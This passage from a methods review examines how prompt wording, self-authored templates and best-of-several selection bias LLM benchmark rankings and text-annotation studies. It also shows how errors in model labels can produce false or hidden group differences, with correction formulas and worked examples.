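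$$\text{bias}_m = \theta_{m,m} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{o \neq m}\theta_{m,o}.$$

Here $\theta_{m,o}$ is model $m$'s rank on the test written by model $o$, and $K$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is best, so a negative value means a model does better on its own test.

When an independent program scored the translations, the average bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the test also judged the translations, the averages were −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55, respectively. Writing the test therefore gave each model a small advantage, at most a quarter of a place in a ranking of three, and judging the translations as well increased it.

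Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to repetitive writing in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Severe repetition affected 22 per cent of Gemini's texts, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than other models did. Xu and colleagues expect such repetition to matter much less in widely used languages.

A model that writes a classification template has less influence, because it can't choose easier Mill Road posts and a few sentences of English leave little room for unusual phrasing. But every post uses the same template, so any advantage from its wording would not average out over more posts.

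### GPT-4o as a common author

Several of the prompt-sensitivity studies discussed earlier used templates written by OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o. Pecher and colleagues tested only Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so their templates could not have favoured GPT-4o. But Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write all twelve templates for each benchmark, and also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. If a model follows prompts more easily when they were written by another model from the same developer, all twelve templates may have favoured these two, and averaging over the templates would not have removed the bias.

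Using prompts from a single writer may also make prompt sensitivity look smaller than it is. In Ye and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, accuracy varied less across GPT-4's paraphrases than across prompts that GPT-4 had rewritten after seeing errors. A dozen paraphrases from GPT-4o would probably vary less than templates written by several people and models.

### Crossing authors with tested models

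To isolate an author advantage, each model has to write templates and every model has to be tested on all of them. Suppose models A and B each write a set of templates for the Mill Road task, with these average accuracies in per cent:

| Author of the templates | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Each model scores 2 points higher with its own templates than with the other's. A leads B by 4 points with A's templates and ties with B's, so a researcher who used only one set of templates would conclude either that A is better or that the two are equal, depending on which model wrote the set.

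With $K$ models, let $s_{m,a}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ with templates by author $a$. The average author advantage is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m s_{m,m} - \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m \neq a} s_{m,a},$$

the average score with a model's own templates minus the average with borrowed ones. In the example, this is 81 − 79, or 2 points. Every model and every author has equal weight in both averages, so a generally strong model or a generally good author doesn't affect the result.

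Testing only A could make better templates look like an author advantage. Suppose A scores 84 with its own templates and 80 with B's, while B scores 80 with A's templates and 76 with its own. Both models score 4 points higher with A's templates, so the formula gives an author advantage of zero.

Each author also needs to write several templates. With two models and $k$ templates per author, the standard error of $\delta$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of A's lead across templates by the same author. If $\sigma$ is 4 points, one template per author gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large to detect a 2-point advantage. Ten templates per author reduce it to 0.9.

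In a test of drafting, every author should receive the same task description, labels and answer format, but no labelled posts. Researchers should also score all the answers in the same way. Otherwise, model A could appear to have an advantage only because the scoring script accepts more of the answers its templates produce. People could also write a set of templates, which would show whether people or models write better ones in general.

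To test whether models favour their own paraphrases, researchers could have every model reword the same human-written prompts. To test prompt optimisation, they would need to vary the model that writes the prompt separately from the model whose errors guide the revisions, then test every model on every resulting prompt. With two models, this gives four kinds of prompt and eight scores. If a model does especially well with prompts tuned on its own errors, whichever model wrote them, the benefit comes from error correction. Familiar wording is the more likely explanation if the model does especially well with prompts it wrote itself, whichever model's errors guided the revisions.

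## Model rankings under one shared prompt and under tuned prompts

Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, leaves the system prompt empty for all models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses zero-shot instructions, and the company publishes its templates. But models respond differently to the same wording, so the choice of prompt can affect which model ranks first.

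### Early evidence from paraphrases and formats

Mizrahi and colleagues measured how far rankings agree across paraphrases with Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{m^2(n^2-1)/12},$$

where $m$ is the number of templates, $n$ is the number of models and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks. The denominator is the largest variance these sums can have. $W$ is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common.

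On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, all of them classification or multiple choice, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the answer format, which probably prevented some invalid answers and so made the rankings more stable. Each template was tested on only 100 items, so chance explains some of the changes in rank among models with similar scores.

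In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 30 prompt formats on each of 19 base models, using four classification datasets and including two solved examples in most prompts. Only a few pairs of models shared at least seven of their ten best formats, while two random lists of ten would share about three. A format that suits one model can therefore be a poor choice for another.

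They recommended either averaging results over several templates or testing each model with its own best template. They also tried averaging the label probabilities from five templates before choosing a label. On film reviews, this raised Falcon 40B's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.17 to 0.01, but it took five times as much computation.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

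In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a better prompt changes an established leaderboard. They compared the standard zero-shot prompt in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark framework, with four alternatives built in DSPy, a programming framework for prompts. The standard prompt does not ask for reasoning.

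One alternative prompt used HELM's instruction in DSPy's template, and another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The optimisers BFRS and MIPROv2 produced the other two, which included a request for reasoning and up to three solved examples, so they were not zero-shot. BFRS searches for good examples, and MIPROv2 also rewrites the instruction.

The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) over the seven benchmarks. The last column is the highest of the five averages.

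| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy template | With reasoning | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

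The best prompt raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, and nearly 5 of those came from asking for reasoning. The optimised prompts averaged 66.3 per cent, almost the same as the plain reasoning prompt. In a separate test on medical calculations, Aali and colleagues changed only whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20 to 27 per cent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 22 per cent for Qwen3 4B.

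Optimisation sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama scored 68.5 per cent with the reasoning prompt but 56.5 per cent with the prompt from MIPROv2. The optimisers had just 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, which may explain the drop.

o3 Mini gained least, probably because it reasons before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. HELM's prompt therefore gave it an advantage over models that needed the request. With each model's best prompt, its lead over Claude fell from 6.1 to 3.4 points.

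The best prompts changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1 to 76.3 per cent under HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 under the best prompts. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend 2.4 to 3.1 points on either side of each score, so they overlap in both comparisons. If the errors are independent, Claude's 2.2-point lead has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, so the data don't establish which model is better in either case. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because both models answered the same 1,000 questions.

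This reversal didn't require a different prompt for each model. When both models got the same reasoning prompt, Claude led by 79.7 to 76.2.

Two other changes have stronger support. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead, well outside the margin of error. On medical calculations, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude disappeared. But the six models ranked in the same order by overall average under HELM's prompt, the reasoning prompt and the best prompts. The prompt is therefore more of a concern when choosing a model for one task than when reading the overall leaderboard.

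### Smaller effects in classification

Of the seven benchmarks, Medec, in which models must find errors in 597 clinical texts, is the most similar to text classification. With the best prompt, the four commercial models gained 0 to 1.8 points, less than the margin of error of about 4 points. Asking for reasoning lowered Claude's score from 62.8 to 61.8 per cent and left Gemini's almost unchanged.

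Aali and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the medical knowledge to do better. That can't fully explain the open models' results, because Qwen3 4B gained 4.5 points and Llama gained 9.1, most of it from the reasoning prompt. Llama moved from fifth place to third, though it finished only 1.2 points ahead of Gemini.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, also found that model rankings changed when prompts were tuned. They tuned prompts separately for each of five anonymised models on eight tasks, three public and five from the software company SAP. They compared the rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With tuned instructions and no solved examples, $\tau$ averaged only 0.23.

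One of the eight tasks was ordinary classification, in which the models sorted requests to a digital assistant into three categories. On this task, $\tau$ was 0.95, and tuning raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points (three of the 158 test requests).

The low average partly reflects small differences and scoring problems. On OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, four of the five models scored between 95 and 97.4 per cent before tuning, so a few answers could change their order. The fifth rose from 66 to 97 per cent after tuning, which seems more likely to come from a corrected answer format than from new knowledge of science.

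Tuning a prompt can raise a model's score by fixing its answer format. In one mathematics example, a model correctly concluded that Tom has "91 trees left after 10 years", but the scoring script took the last number, 10, as its answer. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end, so some of the measured gain came from placing answers where the script could find them. The choice of judge model can likewise change rankings even when the answers stay the same.

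Rankings can also change a lot when scores barely change. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14 per cent of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models shifted by as many as seven places because many in the middle had nearly equal scores. The top and bottom groups stayed separate.

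### Two ideas of a fair comparison

If model A labels more Mill Road posts correctly than model B under a shared prompt, the difference can't be due to one model having had a better prompt engineer. According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's creators chose simple, generic prompts partly to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that needs special wording deserves its lower score because it is less useful to most people.

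Using the same prompt for every model can still favor one of them. The prompt may happen to suit that model, or the model may have written it and perform best with its own wording. HELM's prompt, for example, doesn't ask for reasoning, an ordinary design choice that can affect some models more than others.

Sadjoli and colleagues argue that a company choosing a model for an application should compare the candidates with a prompt tuned for each, because it will tune the prompt for whichever model it picks. The argument is convincing if the company has labelled data and will run one fixed prompt many times. Prompts tuned for one model often work less well on another, so tuning for only one candidate would favour it.

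A tuned score depends on the optimiser, the amount of labelled data and luck in the search, as well as on the model. Aali and colleagues' most expensive optimisation run cost less than $10, but for Medec they used 2,070 labelled texts for training and validation. Labelling that many posts by hand would cost a researcher far more than the computing.

Tuning is least fair when some models get more of it than others. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. People who submit a model can choose its prompts. When bge-large got its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any model, including the one that had been last, could come first if it got its best prompts and the others got their worst.

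A shared prompt that asks for reasoning would be a reasonable compromise on Aali and colleagues' benchmarks, since it gave nearly all the benefit of tuning without labelled data. It is a weaker choice for classification, because the gains on Medec were small for most models, and Atreja and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 labelled sentiment less accurately when it had to explain its answers.

### The best of ten prompts

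Reporting the best of several prompts also creates a statistical bias. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates for the Mill Road task, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and tests each on its own sample of 100 posts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points, so some templates will look better than others by luck. With $K$ equally good templates, true accuracy $A$ and $n$ posts per template, the expected best score is approximately

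$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat{A}_k\right] \approx A + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is about 1.54, which gives $0.70 + 1.54 \times 0.046$, or 77 per cent. The researcher would report 7 points of accuracy that don't exist. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In practice, researchers usually test all templates on the same posts. An unusually easy sample then raises every score together and gives no template an advantage over the others. Only posts that some templates get right and others get wrong can separate them. If two templates differ in this way on a share $q$ of posts, the expected inflation is about

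$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}.$$

With $q = 0.10$, the expected best score is 73.4 per cent instead of 77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same idea in a more general model, where the candidates can also differ in quality.

A held-out test set removes the remaining bias. The researcher picks a template using one set of 100 posts and reports its accuracy on another 100, where the expected score is 70 per cent again. That score is still imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the split is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the labelled texts, because the bias comes from the researcher's choice of template.

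The best prompt is often just as uncertain. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on five random samples of 200 MMLU questions. With Mistral 7B, a different prompt came first on every sample.

### Measured inflation

Hu and Tang found that small selection sets greatly inflated scores. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping each new version only if it scored better. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the task and model, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items.

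Established prompt optimisers also raised validation scores more than held-out accuracy. When the task was to classify bank customers' queries into 77 intents, GEPA's validation score rose by 18.8 points with 16 validation items, but accuracy on 600 held-out queries rose by only 1.2 points. On the same task, MIPROv2 returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores were 5 points higher.

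Inflation is usually smaller with more data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) gives an example from multilingual toxicity classification, where each optimisation run produced 5 to 17 candidate prompts. On 1,000 test texts, the highest-scoring candidate scored an average of 0.021 higher than the prompt the optimiser had returned. When the researchers chose the candidate on one half of the texts and scored it on the other, it scored an average of 0.001 lower than the returned prompt.

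Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, report that choosing and scoring a prompt on the same MMLU-Pro questions overstated performance by 1 to 3 points on average across 11 open models. Most of that gap may reflect real differences between prompts, because their reference value is a nearly equally weighted average over all the candidate prompts, and a prompt that really is better than the others will score above it. When they chose the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, it still exceeded the reference by 0.1 to 2.3 points. The difference between the two methods, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better estimate of the winner's curse, the inflation caused by choosing and scoring on the same questions.

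Aali and colleagues' best-prompt scores must also contain a little of this bias. Their optimisers never saw the test questions, but the researchers took the highest of five test scores for each model. This raised the overall averages only slightly at most, because the reasoning prompt alone reached 66.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for the best of five.

For a ranking, the bias matters most when models get different numbers of attempts. In the example with shared posts, if the Mill Road researcher tries ten templates on model A and one on an equally accurate model B, A will lead by an expected 3.4 points. Giving both models ten attempts does not fully solve this, because the inflation is larger for the model whose answers change more. With $q = 0.20$ for A and $q = 0.05$ for B, the expected inflation is 4.9 points for A and 2.4 for B, so A still has an expected false lead of about 2.4 points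 unless the researcher scores the chosen templates on new posts.

Picking the top model from a leaderboard biases its score upward, just as picking the best of several prompts does, even if each model was tested with only one prompt. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this bias is about 1.4 times as large on a leaderboard with half as many tasks.

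## Wrong research conclusions from model-labelled text

Researchers usually label texts to compare groups, such as the manifestos of two parties. When they use a model's labels in a statistical test, errors in the labels can produce a false difference or hide a real one. A researcher can also label the texts with many different prompts and report only the one that gives the desired result.

Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured both dangers in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

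### Accurate labels and false differences

Suppose a researcher has 500 Mill Road posts by shop owners and 500 by other residents, and wants to know which group supports the closure more. The model never labels an opponent as a supporter, but it misses 5 per cent of supporters among other residents and 25 per cent among shop owners, who tend to express support grudgingly ("My shop will cope"). The table shows what the researcher would find if both groups actually supported the closure equally, and if shop owners supported it more.

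| Case | Source of labels | Residents' support | Shop owners' support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | Truth | 40% | 40% | – |
| | Model | 38% | 30% | 94% |
| Real difference | Truth | 40% | 48% | – |
| | Model | 38% | 36% | 93% |

In the first case, the model's labels create a statistically significant 8-point gap (p = 0.007). In the second, they hide a real 8-point gap that correct labels would have shown (p = 0.01).

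If group $g$ has true support $p_g$, and the model misses a share $m_g$ of supporters and wrongly adds a share $f_g$ of the others, measured support is

$$\hat{p}_g = p_g(1-m_g) + (1-p_g)f_g.$$

When both groups have the same error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-m-f$, where $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Errors then shrink a real difference but can't create one. When the error rates differ between groups, the measured gap can be too large, too small or reversed, and collecting more posts makes a false gap look more certain.

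Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. With labels from an annotator that mislabelled 15 per cent of records at random, the estimate was 0.62. Two annotators with about 94 per cent accuracy led to larger errors. The estimate was 0.37 with the one that mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and 1.43 with the one that mostly missed them in patients who didn't.

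They then had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. Every model's scores showed a benefit, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. GPT-OSS 120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, but Gemma 3 27B's gave the effect estimate closest to the human one.

An ordinary accuracy check can easily miss such differences. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, recommend testing the final prompt on at least 100 to 200 random texts. A sample of 100 Mill Road posts would contain about 20 supporters among residents and 20 among shop owners. The model would miss about one of the residents and five of the shop owners, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

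### The risk from an ordinary choice of prompt

Baumann and colleagues took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies and labelled the texts with 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families. Each task had five to seven prompts. OpenAI's o3 wrote 72 of the 199 prompts by paraphrasing existing ones. The 18 models produced 13 million labels.

The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One tested whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. About half of the comparisons used original information such as party or gender, and the rest split the texts by keyword, by length or at random. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and another with the model's. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from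 the human-based one at the 5 per cent significance level.

Their risk measure is the chance that a randomly chosen configuration, meaning a model and a prompt, leads to a wrong conclusion:

$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{false}} + R_{\text{missed}} + R_{\text{reversed}}\right).$$

$R_{\text{false}}$ is the rate of false positives among hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels. The other two are the rates of missed and reversed effects among hypotheses with a significant difference in those labels. Both kinds of hypothesis therefore have equal weight. The table gives the results in per cent.

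| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

Random labels rarely produce false positives because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels produced three times as many false positives as random labels did, which suggests that its errors often differed between groups. On one task, even a configuration with an F1 score of 0.93 had a 50 per cent risk of leading to a wrong conclusion.

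Some of these "wrong" conclusions arise when a p-value only just crosses the significance threshold. For example, a difference with a p-value of 0.06 using human labels and 0.04 using model labels counts as a false positive, even though the two estimates are almost the same. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly, the two differed significantly in only 58 to 66 per cent of the wrong conclusions. The 31 per cent figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often a study's conclusion would change, but it overestimates how often the model's labels demonstrably distorted the effect.

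### Searching for a result

The other measure, feasibility, is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration leads to a particular wrong conclusion. It shows how often a researcher could reach that conclusion by trying every configuration and reporting only one. The last column counts a hypothesis only if at least two prompts led to the wrong conclusion with the same model.

| Wrong conclusion | All 18 models | Seven strongest models | Seven strongest, two prompts |
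|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| Missed effect | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Reversed effect | 68.1% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

The 94.4 per cent figure comes from searching through up to 126 combinations of models and prompts, so it doesn't quite support Baumann and colleagues' claim that "just a handful of prompt paraphrases" can make virtually anything look significant. Such a search is still cheap, since labelling all the texts with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini cost about $520 and a model can write the paraphrases.

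The study also reported that prompt choices barely affect the risk, which seems to conflict with these figures. In a regression predicting wrong conclusions, the presence of solved examples accounted for 0.1 per cent of the explained variance and the level of detail for 0.01 per cent. But the regression included only these two general properties of prompts, so it could not measure the effect of rewording a prompt at the same level of detail, even though a model's best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average.

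Even if every wording has the same average risk of a false positive, trying several gives a researcher more chances to find one. Suppose five paraphrases each produce false positives for 26 per cent of null hypotheses. If the errors are independent, a researcher who tries all five will find at least one false positive for $1-0.74^5$, or 78 per cent, of null hypotheses. If all five produce false positives for the same hypotheses, the figure stays at 26 per cent.

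In practice, the errors of different configurations partly overlap. If the errors of seven models with five prompts each were independent, at least one configuration would produce a false positive for nearly every null hypothesis. The observed figure of 69.7 per cent implies that the errors overlap a great deal, but researchers could still often select a configuration that gives a false positive.

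### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Baumann and colleagues limited every answer to 20 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. The risk of wrong conclusions fell as models became larger and more capable, so it may well be lower for today's best models.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026 on two questions where there was no effect to find. In one task, the models judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written when each prompt contained one review, but 11 to 13 per cent when each contained ten. A researcher could have reported the higher figure as evidence of widespread AI reviewing.

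The other task was to decide which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as successfully hacked if the model chose that day in at least 53 per cent of cases. This threshold is too low for 100 diaries, where a result must reach 59 per cent to be significant in a one-sided test. Only two of about 180 results did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

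Of the diary results that reached 53 per cent, 73 per cent fell below that threshold on the next model released. Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that hacks often fail to carry over to new models. But chance alone would put about three-quarters below the threshold, because only about a quarter of all the results reached it.

The diary task therefore provides little evidence that the newer models are easy to manipulate. But it was a single comparison, so it is weak evidence of how these models would perform on Baumann and colleagues' thousands of hypotheses.

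### Human agreement

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between the risk of a wrong conclusion on a task and how well human annotators agreed. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' evidence that models disagree most on the texts that people disagree about.

The two results are compatible because Baumann and colleagues compared whole tasks, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared individual texts. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, because they needed a reliable standard. After that, only five of the 37 tasks had a known agreement score below 1, so there was little variation in agreement left to correlate with risk.

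Their findings still show that clear texts can lead to wrong conclusions too, especially in a small dataset where a few labels can change the result. For 150 tweets on which all the human annotators agreed, GPT-4o's risk of a wrong conclusion was 51 per cent.

### What human labels can correct

A random sample of human labels can reveal how far the model's errors shift each group's result. If $N$ is the number of posts in a group and $S$ is a random sample of $n$ posts that a person has read, corrected support is

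$$\hat{p}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i-\hat{y}_i),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the model labels post $i$ "support", and $y_i$ is 1 if the person does. In the case with no real difference, a person who reads 100 posts from each group will on average find ten missed supporters among the shop owners and two among the residents. Adding these errors back raises the estimates from 30 and 38 per cent to 40 per cent each, so the false gap disappears.

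The sample has to include posts with every label. A researcher who checked only the posts labelled "support" would find no errors, because the model's only mistakes are supporters it missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a real application with the same pattern, in which correcting missed cases removed all the bias and correcting false positives removed none.

Correction makes the estimate less precise. In the Mill Road example, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points with uncorrected labels, 4.3 with the correction and 6.9 with only the 200 human labels. If shop owners really were 8 points more supportive, the corrected test would detect the difference about 44 per cent of the time, and a test using only the human labels about 21 per cent of the time.

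Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Model labels, alone or combined with some human labels, gave false positive rates of 30 to 38 per cent. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, reduced the rate to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning, which extends the correction above to regressions, also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a test that produces too many false positives will also detect many real effects.

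Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20 per cent. This seems to contradict Ludwig and colleagues (2025). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that they obtained more precise estimates by combining model and human labels than by using human labels alone. Their gains were larger when the model's labels were more reliable, as expected from the correction formula.

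Baumann and colleagues' test favoured human labels because they drew the 1,000 labels from the same dataset that defined the right conclusion, and the sample could make up as much as 70 per cent of that dataset. Such a large sample will usually lead to the same conclusion as the full dataset. A researcher with 1,000 human labels and a million unlabelled posts may well do better with a corrected analysis that uses an accurate model.

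*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes corrected regressions more efficient by using the model's probability for every label instead of only its top choice. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines at least three imperfect labels per text, from people or models, without treating any of them as the truth.

Thomas and colleagues point out that correction does not stop a researcher from choosing among results. If ten prompts lead to ten independent corrected tests, each with a 5 per cent false positive rate, at least one will be significant 40 per cent of the time when there is no effect. The chance is lower if the tests share human labels, but it stays above 5 per cent unless the researcher commits to one prompt in advance or accounts for all ten.

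## How a study should report sensitivity to its prompts

To show whether another prompt would have led to a different result, a study has to run several templates and report how much its results varied. Correcting the model's labels with human ones doesn't show this. Researchers have proposed some measures of variation that compare average scores and others that compare the labels of individual texts, so the same model can look stable on one measure and unstable on another.

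### Two models under five templates

Suppose a researcher tests models A and B on the same 500 labelled Mill Road posts, using five templates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Template | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| 2 | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 3 | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 5 | 83 | 76 | 7 |
| Mean | 77.0 | 76.0 | 1.0 |
| Range | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 5.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

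With $T$ templates, accuracy $A_t$ under template $t$ and mean accuracy $\bar{A}$, the last two rows are

$$\text{range} = \max_t A_t - \min_t A_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A_t-\bar{A})^2}.$$

The range shows how far apart two researchers' scores could be if each used a single template, but it grows as a study adds templates. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the expected range is 12 points with five templates and 26 with 100. The standard deviation doesn't grow like this, though five templates give only a rough estimate of it. For model A, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 3.1 to 14.7 points.

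A leads by 1 point on average and in three of the five templates. With $\bar{d}$ as the mean lead and $s_d$ as its standard deviation across templates, the 95 per cent t-interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{0.975,\,T-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{T}} = 1 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.64}{\sqrt{5}} = 1 \pm 5.8.$$

The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 4.8-point lead for B to a 6.8-point lead for A. If A's lead kept varying this much, the researcher would need about 85 templates to establish a 1-point lead. A study that used only template 5 would have reported a lead of 7 points.

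The interval assumes that the five templates are a random sample from a larger population and that A's lead is roughly normally distributed across that population. Researchers almost never draw templates at random, so they should describe the population they mean. If GPT-4o paraphrased one original five times, the interval applies to further GPT-4o paraphrases of that original, not to prompts by other researchers. If only these five templates matter, no generalisation is needed, and A's average lead on these posts is exactly 1 point.

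A study also has to make clear which rewordings belong to the population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on scoring language learners' writing, recommends fixing the scoring rules first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different task. The tutorial allows the requested output format to vary between paraphrases, whereas *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) keeps the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method fixed. Messing's rule is better for measuring sensitivity to wording, because a change of format can lower accuracy even when the wording is equally good.

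Which model to use depends on whether the user can test prompts, as well as on the average score. B never fell below 75 per cent, so it may be the better choice for someone who will write one prompt and never test it. Someone with labelled data can use it to choose a prompt, and may prefer A if its 83 per cent holds up on new posts, since the best of several scores tends to be inflated.

For rankings, Spearman's correlation averaged over all pairs of templates contains the same information as Kendall's $W$:

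$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{TW-1}{T-1}.$$

Templates 1 and 2 rank B first and the other three rank A first, so $W$ is 0.04 and the average correlation is −0.2. With only two models, each pair of templates gives a correlation of either 1 or −1, so the measure is crude. It is more useful with ten models, but it still ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A swap between models 0.1 points apart counts as much as one between models 7 points apart, so a study should print the scores beside $W$.

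### Variation from posts and from repeated runs

The t-interval above treats the 500 posts as fixed. If these posts happen to suit A, its lead is too large under every template, so comparing templates can't reveal the problem. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of posts by repeatedly resampling them, keeping each post's ten answers together. If the resulting standard error of the mean lead is 1.9 points, combining it with the 2.1 points from the templates gives $\sqrt{2.1^2+1.9^2}$, or about 2.8 points.

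Small differences between templates can also arise by chance. Suppose B's templates are equally good, but any two of them differ on 5 per cent of the posts, with one right and the other wrong. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates would then be $\sqrt{0.05/(2 \times 500)}$, or 0.7 points, the same as in the table. B's results are therefore no evidence that any template is better than another.

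A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash label survey responses as emotional or neutral. Identical requests sometimes produced different labels at temperature zero, and how often this happened depended on the model and the prompt.

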